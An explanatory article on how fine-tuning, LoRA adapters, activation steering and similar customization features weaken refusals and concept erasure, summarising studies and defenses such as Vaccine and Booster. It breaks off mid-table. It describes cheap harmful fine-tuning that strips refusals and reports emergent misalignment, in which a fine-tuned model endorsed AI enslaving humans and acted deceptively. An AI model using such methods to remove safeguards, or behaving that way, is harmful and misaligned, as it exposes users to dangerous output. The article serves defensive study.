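# How Steering and Customization Features Can Undo Safety Training in Language and Image Models

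## What do customization features change, and what does safety training put in place?

Companies that build language and image models usually train them not to produce harmful output, such as instructions for making a weapon or sexual images of a real person. Many also let users customize the models. A law firm can train a chatbot further on its own documents, and an illustrator can teach an image model to draw a new character. Because customization and safety training act on the same network, a change that is useful to the customer can also weaken the safety training. Some users do this deliberately, while others don't realize it has happened.

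### How the two kinds of model produce output

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a score for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words: "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. Lowering it makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. In the textbook's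 example, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1.

Training sets a model's weights, which then stay the same from one request to the next. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes as it processes a particular text. When a model declines a request, it generates the refusal token by token, as it does any other answer. After a harmful request, a phrase like "I'm sorry" is a very probable opening, and once the software has selected it, a polite refusal is the probable continuation. Anything that changes the probabilities of those first few tokens can therefore change the whole answer.

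To build a text-to-image diffusion model, developers add noise to real pictures in small steps and train a network to predict what they added. To make a new picture, the software starts from random noise and subtracts the predicted noise, step by step, until an image emerges. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) did this with much less computation by working on compressed pictures. One network shrinks pictures to a compact code, the denoising happens on the code, and a decoder expands the result to full size. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image models, works this way.

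A text encoder looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token in the prompt and combines these vectors into a representation of the whole prompt. Cross-attention then lets each region of the developing image draw on the words most relevant to it. Samplers commonly predict the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference. The guidance scale, which *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) lists among the basics of diffusion models, sets how much they exaggerate it, and so how strongly the prompt steers the image.

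### What safety training and concept erasure aim at

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a language model into three stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests paired with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as accepted and one as rejected, and makes the accepted kind more likely. In the textbook's example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The accepted answer is a refusal, and the rejected one starts to explain how.

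Safety training is any training after pretraining that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or avoid harmful output. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that developers struggle to remove it afterward.

For years the main goal of safety training was refusal, but some developers have since widened it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model learns to choose among a direct answer, an answer that stays general where details would be dangerous, and a refusal that suggests a harmless alternative. During reinforcement learning (training by reward), each answer to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between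 0 and 1. The reward is *h* × *s*, so a plainly unsafe answer gets nothing however useful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. *ALTSTEER* (2026) places this method in a growing line of work that aims for more than refusal. Because a model may now answer a risky question without refusing or doing harm, counting refusals is no longer enough to measure safety.

An image model normally returns a picture for any prompt, so its developers need other ways to limit what it produces. They can put a filter around the model, or they can change the model itself by concept erasure, so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) uses "concept" broadly, to include the Eiffel Tower, Van Gogh's style, freedom and nudity. Erasure methods may alter the text encoder, the cross-attention or the denoising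 network. They should preserve the model's other abilities, so a model that has lost Van Gogh's style, for example, should still draw a decent car.

### Suppressing a behavior and removing an ability

A model that declines to explain something may still contain all the information needed to explain it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict standard for unlearning a behavior. The model should be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data with every example of that behavior removed. The paper uses "untraining" for the weaker operation of canceling the effect of only some examples. If a model was trained on many circles and its developers cancel the effect of two, it still recognizes circles because it learned about them from the others. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that in practice nobody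 may be able to list every example of a behavior in a dataset.

Even the demanding version has limits, because models generalize. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him. They argue more broadly that no one can find a fact among a model's weights and delete it like an entry in a database. Developers can remove items from the training data and retrain at great expense, or they can suppress certain outputs, but these are different goals that need different methods.

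Safety training suppresses unwanted outputs rather than removing the knowledge behind them. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data, while safety training only teaches a model to refuse. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes several levels between suppression and removal. At the lowest, the model stops giving the unwanted output under ordinary prompts, though the knowledge may persist in its weights. At higher levels, the internal representation of that knowledge is weaker, and at the highest, the knowledge is removed. The survey places even most gradient-based unlearning methods at the lowest level, so calling a model "unlearned" is weak evidence about what it can still do. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", similarly criticizes tests of unlearning because a model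 can stop reciting particular examples but keep the skills it learned from them, which further training may bring out again.

The same doubt applies to image models. If a model answers a request for a dog with some other coherent image, this does not prove that the concept "dog" has been erased. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, observe that a diffusion model also produces a coherent image when the prompt is a random string of letters. The model may be unable to draw dogs, which they call destruction-based removal, or it may still be able to draw them but no longer do so in response to the word "dog", which they call guidance-based avoidance. Researchers disagree about which of these erasure should achieve. Xie and colleagues describe erasure as targeted suppression and distinguish it from machine unlearning, whereas the definition of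 Triantafillou and colleagues would count the removal of a concept as unlearning in the full sense.

Developers have good reason to suppress dangerous knowledge rather than remove it, because much of it is also useful. A model that knew no toxicology, for example, would be little help to a pharmacist. But users can still recover a suppressed ability, and customization gives them several ways to do so.

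### Where each feature intervenes

The features differ in which part of the process they touch.

| Feature | What the user changes | What stays the same | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | The design of the network | As long as the customized copy exists |
| LoRA adapter | A small set of added weights | The original weights | While the adapter is attached |
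| Textual inversion | An added input embedding | All of the image model's weights | Whenever a prompt contains the new "word" |
| Activation steering | Activations during a run | The weights and the prompt | While the software adds the vector |
| Prompts and prompt weighting | The input, or how strongly each part of it counts | The weights | One request |
| Sampling settings | How predictions become output | The weights and the prompt | One request |

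Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. For a chatbot, the user supplies example requests with the responses they want, and training adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) writes out the standard objective, which contains no term for safety. If changing a weight that supports refusal helps fit the new examples, training will change it. A LoRA adapter customizes a model by adding a small set of weights, the product of two thin matrices, and leaves the original weights fixed.

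Textual inversion works on the model's input. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced it so that people could ask for things that are hard to describe in words, such as one particular teapot. The user provides a few pictures, and the software searches for an embedding that makes the frozen model reconstruct them. It then assigns that embedding to an invented word, which the user can put into ordinary sentences to ask for the teapot on a beach or in an oil painting. Because an embedding is a list of continuous numbers, the search can find one that doesn't belong to any existing word.

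Activation steering strengthens or weakens a behavior by adding a steering vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. Developers use it to make a model more likely to answer, keep it in a persona, or get output in a fixed format. Some steering vectors come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits activations into many features, each of which people can often label and turn up or down. Steering changes the probabilities of the next token, including the probability of a refusal, so it can weaken a model's safeguards without changing its weights.

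Prompts and sampling settings are the lightest controls, and nearly every user has some of them. Jurafsky and Martin note that prompting changes only the context and the activations, not the weights. Prompt weighting, common in image tools, lets users set how strongly each part of a prompt influences the image, including the parts of a negative prompt, which names what to avoid. Sampling settings include temperature and the guidance scale.

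### Hosted services and open weights

A provider's options for dealing with these problems depend on where the model's weights are. In a hosted service, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and users reach the model through a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The provider can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, patch the model or take it offline. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and change. CTC West Point, a counterterrorism research center at the US Military Academy, makes the same distinction, saying that nobody can recall a published model. Filters released with the weights work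 only if users leave them on.

A fine-tuning API falls between the two. It is a hosted service that trains a customized copy of a model on a customer's data without handing over the weights. The provider can screen the data before training, test the copy afterwards and withdraw it if necessary. But the customer can still change the weights indirectly, and Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) argues that such APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. That seems right about what can go wrong, but it understates the provider's ability to shut down a dangerous copy it finds on its own servers.

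### Who weakens the safeguards, and who exploits the result

Safeguards can fail in three situations that call for different remedies. Two of these are deliberate removal, in which the person customizing the model wants to remove the refusals or undo the erasure, and accidental loss, in which customization for an innocent purpose weakens the safeguards anyway. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model into a study aid for high school students, assumes the original safety training will carry over and never checks. The students may then receive harmful content unrelated to their schoolwork, and the company may face legal consequences.

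In third-party exploitation, the attacker is someone other than the person who customized the model. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who steers a model for a harmless reason and offers the steered version to the public. The attacker cannot see or alter the steering and can only send prompts, revising them based on the replies. If the steering has narrowed the margin by which the model refuses, prompts that would have failed against the original may now succeed.

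Screening customers and their data may catch deliberate removal of safety training, but it does little about accidental loss, because the customer is honest and the data look harmless. Testing the customized model works better in that case. To detect third-party exploitation, the test has to include prompts that an attacker has reworked, because a model can refuse every plainly worded harmful request and still comply with a disguised one.

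### Attack success rate and false refusal

Such tests usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests. The model refuses 80, answers 8 in a general and harmless way, and gives harmful answers to the other 12, so its ASR is 12 percent. The tester then sends 100 harmless requests, including some that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen program. The model refuses 7 of the 100, so its false refusal rate is 7 percent. Testers need both rates because a model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR of zero but a false refusal rate of 100 percent.

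An ASR also depends on how a study judges whether an answer is harmful. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s in what they call the harmfulness rate. Xiong and colleagues used a classifier that makes a yes-or-no decision. The same answer may count as a successful attack under one rule but not the other, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. With 100 prompts, chance alone can also move a rate of 12 percent by about six points in either direction.

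For image models, researchers often use a classifier to detect the erased concept in generated pictures and report how often it appears. Lu and colleagues also report the model's performance on unrelated concepts. Much like false refusal, this measure shows how much harmless ability the model lost through the erasure.

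## Why does fine-tuning weaken a language model's refusals?

When a customer fine-tunes a chatbot, training raises the probability of the answers in the customer's data. Qi and colleagues write the goal as finding the change in weights, Δθ, that minimizes

Σᵢ −log *p*(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*, *uᵢ*; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the safety-trained model's weights, *u* for a user's request, *s* for the developer's standing instructions and *a* for the answer the customer wants. Each token of the answer adds a penalty, which is about 0.1 if the model already gives that token a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training therefore changes the weights most when the examples differ most from what the model does now.

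A safety-trained model gives a very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer, so every harmful example in the fine-tuning data produces a large correction. This is enough to explain how someone can remove refusals deliberately. It is much less obvious why a model trained on summaries or arithmetic should lose refusals too. Such data contain nothing about refusing, and in principle a model could learn from them without changing its refusals. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why refusals often weaken anyway.

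### LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which is expensive for a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the LoRA adapter as a cheaper method. Where the original model uses a weight matrix *W*, the customized one uses

*W* + *BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r*, called the rank, is small. Training changes only *A* and *B*. *B* starts as all zeros, so the customized model at first behaves exactly like the original.

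*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4096 as a typical matrix dimension and uses a rank of 8. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536 trainable values, about 0.4 percent of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. In one setup for GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each customized version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A company can keep one copy of the base model and switch between customers' versions by swapping adapters.

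A rank-8 adapter can change a matrix's output in at most eight independent directions. Refusals may depend on only a few directions, so this limit does not necessarily protect them. How much protection it gives in practice depends on the model and on how much data the customer uses.

### The founding study

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its fine-tuning API, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They tested each model on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. They distinguished three levels of risk by how visible the harm in the training data is: openly harmful examples, implicitly harmful examples, and ordinary data from a customer with no bad intent. The table gives each model's harmfulness rate, which is the share of its answers that received the worst score.

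| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 implicitly harmful examples (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

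Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 10 openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had become willing to help with harmful requests in general.

The bottom two rows worried people more, because Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers that thousands of developers had used. These datasets did less damage, and it varied by subject. In both models, refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Qi and colleagues suspected that the original safety training had covered some subjects less thoroughly. More aggressive training settings generally weakened refusals further, which helps explain why later studies of similar data disagree so much about the size of the effect.

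Both models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. Later work has confirmed that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusals, but it hasn't shown that this always happens.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. The probability of a harmful answer is the product of two factors:

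*p*(harmful opening | request) × *p*(the rest | request, harmful opening)

Safety training can make this product tiny by reducing the first factor alone. The second factor, the chance that the model continues a harmful answer once it has begun one, may stay about as high as pretraining left it, because standard methods do little to lower it. The example refusals that people write for training don't begin with half a harmful answer. And once a model reliably opens with an apology, it almost never produces a harmful opening for further training to penalize.

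The evidence for this is good. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to the 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers also tested the base version of the model, which had no safety training, and found that starting its answers with a refusal phrase made it look nearly as safe as a trained model. Its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6 percent to 2.1 percent with the most effective phrase. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4 percent to 1.0 percent.

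Harmful fine-tuning changed the opening tokens of responses first and most, as expected if safety depends on them. These tokens had the largest penalties during fine-tuning, and the model's predictions for them moved furthest from the original model's. The attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates to the weights and to 87.9 percent after six.

Qi and colleagues also tested the idea by repeating the fine-tuning with a term that strongly discouraged changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens and left later ones almost free to change. With harmful examples, Llama-2's attack success rate was 4.6 percent with the term and 88.9 percent without it. With an ordinary dataset of dialogue summaries, the rate was 3.2 percent instead of 23.4 percent, and the summaries were nearly as good. This is more convincing than observing that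 fine-tuning changes the early tokens a lot, because it shows that limiting those changes avoids most of the damage.

Shallow refusals don't fully explain two of the same paper's results. Gemma and Llama-2 both opened 96.7 percent of their refusals with a stock phrase, so Gemma's safety training should have been equally fragile. Yet fine-tuning on the summaries raised Gemma's attack success rate only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent, so shallow refusals alone can't explain why Llama-2 lost its refusals and Gemma didn't. Training Llama-2 to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening also made it more resistant to fine-tuning on ordinary data, but it still gave way to harmful data.

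Developers can also change the depth of safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a version that presents the material in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one. Shallow safety thus seems to result from common training methods and not to be a fixed property of language models.

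### Forgetting, or being overruled

A neural network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one, because training reuses the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Qi and colleagues suggested it in 2023 as one possible reason fine-tuning weakens refusals. If it is the main reason, refusals should weaken further as the new data accumulate, other skills should suffer too, and the model should need substantial retraining to recover. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adopts this view and tests Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with methods designed to prevent forgetting. Good results from such methods would not prove that forgetting is the cause, though, because they keep a model close to its earlier state, which should help whatever the cause.

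In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test. They fine-tuned two newer open-weight models on ordinary Alpaca examples, either by changing all the weights or by training a LoRA adapter, and gave them the same kind of harmful requests as the 2023 study. They also measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

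| Model and training | Attack success rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 63.6% | 69.7% |
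| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 9.1% | 71.7% |

The jump to 75.4 percent after 100 harmless examples came with a loss of almost 14 points on MMLU, and after 5,000 examples the fully fine-tuned Llama scored close to chance. A customer who checked the quality of either model would probably reject it. The result for LoRA with 5,000 examples is more worrying. That Llama model lost only about three points on MMLU, so it would pass for a successful customization, but it answered almost half of the harmful requests with harmful content. The same fine-tuning barely affected Qwen.

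Guo and colleagues conclude that forgetting plays a part with large datasets but does not explain the early collapse. They think the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests but no longer acts on that information. When they measured the signals for refusal and compliance at each layer, they found that the refusal signal still rose through the network after fine-tuning, but the compliance signal had grown stronger and overtook it. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take sound as input, where fine-tuning suppressed refusal but left the detection of harmful requests intact.

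Restoring the refusals also took few examples. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero in a model fine-tuned on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. A model that had lost its knowledge of what is harmful would presumably need more.

Some of the other evidence in the paper is weaker than it looks. Starting the model's answers with an apology cut one version's attack success rate from 59.6 to 2.1 percent. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the old safety knowledge is still there, but the 2024 experiments got much the same effect in base models that had never had safety training. Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 percent of its preference for refusing. That result was nearly inevitable because the next token depends almost entirely on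 those activations.

Their measurements suggest why a small change to the weights can weaken refusals so much. They estimated how sharply the probability of the correct answer responds to such changes, and found that this sensitivity was concentrated in fewer directions in weight space for refusals than for science questions. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49 percent of the total sensitivity they measured for refusals and 27 percent for science questions. If refusals depend on so few directions, an update that happens to disturb them can undo refusals while leaving most other skills intact.

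More of the usual safety training didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained one copy of Llama on about 10,000 more examples of refusals, and it then answered none of the harmful test requests. Fine-tuning it on a hundred ordinary examples raised its attack success rate to 59.6 percent. A perfect score before customization is therefore poor evidence that a model will still refuse harmful requests afterwards.

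### Which data do the damage

Some explanations concern the data rather than the model. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, a 2025 paper by Lei Hsiung and colleagues, proposes that refusals are most fragile when the fine-tuning data resemble the examples used in safety training. A model that learned to refuse from a narrow range of requests would lose that behavior when a customer retrains it on the same range. Companies rarely disclose their safety training, so the researchers tested this by building several chat versions of a base Llama-2 model. Each version learned to refuse from 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, chosen at random or for high or low similarity to the later task. The researchers measured similarity by comparing the model's internal representations of the safety examples and the task data.

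Attack success was up to 10.33 percentage points higher in the versions with high similarity. Because the researchers varied the safety data deliberately, this is decent evidence that similarity contributes. The effect is modest next to the rises of more than 50 points in Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning, so similarity probably changes the size of the loss more than it causes it. A company that knows what its customers will train on can choose safety data that is less similar to it.

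Another explanation is that a minority of ordinary examples happen to push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. If so, training only on the examples that do this least should preserve refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1. Their first selection method reduced the attack success rate from 76.2 percent with random examples to 52.7 percent, so more than half of attacks still succeeded. A second method helped less, and in the version of the model with the most safety training, the selected examples weakened refusals more than random ones did.

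*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how the training answers differ from the model's existing responses. A model may refuse a harmless request because it sounds alarming. If the training data then supply a normal, helpful answer, the model learns to answer where it would have refused, just as it does from harmful examples. Wang and colleagues found that the model can then start answering requests that really are harmful, but only if it was quite likely to refuse the training requests and had no superficial cue that let it learn a narrow exception. In their experiment, two datasets had identical answers and similar refusal rates before training, 91 and 94 percent. After training, the attack success rate was 69 percent with the dataset that lacked an easy cue and 5 percent with the other. They ran each condition only once, but a gap that large is unlikely to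 be chance.

This would explain why some harmless data do much more damage than others. A hospital or a security firm might easily have training data full of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The explanation fits less well with Guo and colleagues' results, in which a hundred unremarkable examples caused a collapse. Wang and colleagues saw comparatively little damage from ordinary data, even though the two groups used overlapping models and versions of the same Alpaca collection. The groups scored answers differently and probably trained with different intensity.

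*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible explanations, including that safety depends on only a sparse set of weights, and that models tend to revert toward what they learned in the much larger pretraining stage, which is called "elasticity". These explanations overlap, and several could be true at once. The first-tokens account has the best experimental support as a description of where the damage happens, because protecting those tokens prevented most of it. Forgetting appears to matter mainly after long training. None of these accounts yet predicts how much a given dataset will weaken a given model's safety, so a customer has to test the fine-tuned model.

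### Reinforcement fine-tuning

The experiments described so far used supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer provides the answers. Providers now also offer reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the grader can be a program that checks whether the answer is correct.

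Reinforcement fine-tuning with checkable rewards seems to weaken refusals much less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models before and after each kind of training on reasoning tasks. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers by an average of 24.8 percentage points, while reinforcement fine-tuning lowered it by 3.2 points.

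They also offer a theoretical reason. Reinforcement fine-tuning usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. The ideal result then multiplies the probability of each way of answering by *w* = exp(*g*/β), where *g* is its chance of earning the reward, and rescales so that the total is 1. If *s* is the chance that an answer is safe, average safety can change by at most

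|Cov(*s*, *w*)| / E[*w*]

where the covariance measures whether safe answers also tend to be the rewarded ones. If correctness in mathematics has nothing to do with safety, the covariance is zero and safety stays where it was. This describes the ideal outcome for each request separately. In a real model all requests share the same weights, so training on algebra can still affect an answer about explosives, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

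The models behind the average of −3.2 points changed in different directions. Some of those that Cho and colleagues tested started with very weak safeguards. One specialized in mathematics answered 62.6 percent of the requests in the largest test set harmfully before reinforcement fine-tuning and 52.6 or 38.0 percent afterwards, depending on the version. The models that already had safety training, which are the kind most customers would use, got slightly worse on that test set: the 7-billion-parameter one went from 14.3 to 17.1 percent after training on mathematics, and the 32-billion one from 9.9 to 15.7. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 32-billion model produced 27.5 percent in one case and 50.3 in another. Other teams had built those two supervised models with their own data, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, but reinforcement fine-tuning still weakened the safeguards much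 less.

The result reverses when the reward favors harm. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Buncher*, gave both methods the same computing budget and found that reinforcement learning weakened refusals more than supervised fine-tuning did. It also reduced performance on ordinary tasks less, with a drop about a quarter smaller. That matters because a model that loses much of its competence along with its refusals is of limited use to a criminal. *Bait* (2026) counts several concurrent studies of AI agents that reached the same conclusion. Microsoft (2026) reported that reinforcement fine-tuning could weaken refusals across 15 open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. What the grader rewards therefore matters more than the choice of method, and a provider that lets customers write their own graders loses much of the safety advantage of reinforcement learning.

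Supervised training on a harmless subject can also weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on grade-school mathematics problems and found substantially weaker refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, though harmful data weakened them more. Nearly all of these newer measurements come from modest-sized open-weight models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the largest models may behave differently.

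### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change more than a model's willingness to refuse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. About 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. This spread from a narrow task to general behavior is called emergent misalignment.

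In one control experiment, the user in the training data asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The broad misbehavior did not appear, although the code was the same. The model had apparently learned from the intent implied by the answers as well as from their content, which makes it difficult to judge a dataset by its answers alone.

The effect also occurs in models other than GPT-4o. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reproduced it in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including a model with only half a billion parameters. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found it after reinforcement learning and in models that had never had safety training. Those models had no refusals to lose, which suggests that the effect is more than a loss of refusals. OpenAI's researchers traced it partly to internal features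 associated with a "toxic persona", and reversed it with a few hundred harmless examples. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) studies the problem in agents that work with images as well as text.

Betley and colleagues' models also refused harmful requests far more often than models fine-tuned to comply with them. A customer who tested such a model only by counting refusals could find it acceptable and miss the deception and bad advice in its answers to ordinary questions.

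## How can a fine-tuning service protect refusals, and at what cost?

A provider that trains models for its customers handles every step from receiving the data to running the finished copy, so it can protect refusals at several points. It can screen the data, start from a model that resists harmful training, limit what training changes, repair the copy, test it before release and watch how people use it. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a defense for the training stage, sorts earlier defenses by the stage at which they act. According to *Antibody* (2026), work on these defenses usually assumes that the provider controls the training and has its own examples of harmful requests, some paired with refusals and some with harmful answers. It also assumes that an unknown share of the customer's data is harmful, and that the customer may or may not know this.

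### Screening the data

A filter scores each uploaded example for harmfulness, and the provider removes or reviews those that score above a threshold. Suppose a customer uploads 10,000 examples, 10 of them harmful. If the filter detects 90 percent of harmful examples and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, it catches 9 harmful examples and misses 1. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless examples, so only about one in twelve flagged examples is harmful.

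The drawbacks depend on what the provider does with the flags. Deleting all 109 flagged examples removes about 1 percent of the customer's data, which most customers could spare. Paying people to read them costs more, and rejecting every dataset with a flag would turn away practically every customer of this size. The provider also can't identify the bad dataset from its 109 flags, because an entirely harmless one would produce about 100, give or take 10 by chance.

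A filter is also most likely to wrongly flag harmless text that sounds dangerous, such as a hospital's questions about overdoses. Deleting those examples removes what the hospital most needs the model to handle. The deletion might still protect refusals, since Wang and colleagues found that training on harmless answers to alarming requests can weaken refusals a lot.

One missed example in 10,000 may not matter much, but a filter's mistakes tend to come in groups. If all ten harmful examples are of a kind the filter handles badly, it may miss them all. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, describes tests on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in which a very small proportion of harmful data weakened the safeguards despite content moderation.

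### Preparing the model beforehand

A provider can also give the model extra safety training once, before customers fine-tune it, and start every job from the resulting model. This is appealing partly because it costs less, since defenses that act during or after fine-tuning add work to each job.

Vaccine, an early method of this kind, starts from the observation that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's activations. It trains the model to keep refusing when something disturbs them. Each training step has two passes. In the first, the software takes an example of a refusal and computes a disturbance for each layer *l*:

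ε*ₗ* = ρ ∇*ₗL* / ‖∇*L*‖

Here *L* is the penalty for failing to produce the refusal, ∇*ₗL* is its gradient with respect to that layer's activations, ‖∇*L*‖ is the length of the gradient across all layers, and ρ sets the size of the disturbance. The formula gives the small change in activations that raises the penalty fastest. In the second pass, the software adds this disturbance and updates the weights so that the model refuses despite it.

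Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, found that disturbing every layer worked less well than disturbing only some. After partly harmful fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 23.8 percent when all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B had been disturbed, but 14.6 percent when only about the first 20 had been. Their version measures how strongly each layer responds to harmful examples and disturbs a few layers at each step, favoring those that respond most strongly. When 10 percent of the customer's data was harmful, the attack success rate was 15.0 percent, compared with 30.9 percent after ordinary safety training. At 40 percent harmful data, it was still 48.3 percent. Accuracy on the customer's task averaged 92.0 percent instead of 94.4, and the method used little enough memory to run on a consumer graphics card.

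Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, aimed instead at how quickly a model learns from harmful examples. Their method chooses weights *w* that minimize

*f*(*w*) + λ [*h*(*w*) − *h*(*w* − α∇*h*(*w*)/‖∇*h*(*w*)‖)]

The first term, *f*, is the loss on refusals, as in ordinary safety training. The first *h* is the loss on harmful answers, which falls as the model gets better at producing them. The second *h* is the same loss after one simulated step of harmful training, of size α. The bracket therefore measures how much an attacker would gain from that step, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes that gain. The exact gradient would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues treat that part as a constant, which leaves three ordinary gradient calculations per training step.

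The researchers gave a base Llama-2-7B this safety training, using 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful answers, and then fine-tuned it as a customer would. In the main test, the customer's data were sentences from film reviews to label as positive or negative, with harmful examples mixed in. They then sent the model 1,000 harmful requests it had not seen.

| Customer's data | ASR, ordinary safety training | ASR, Vaccine | ASR, Booster |
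|---|---|---|---|
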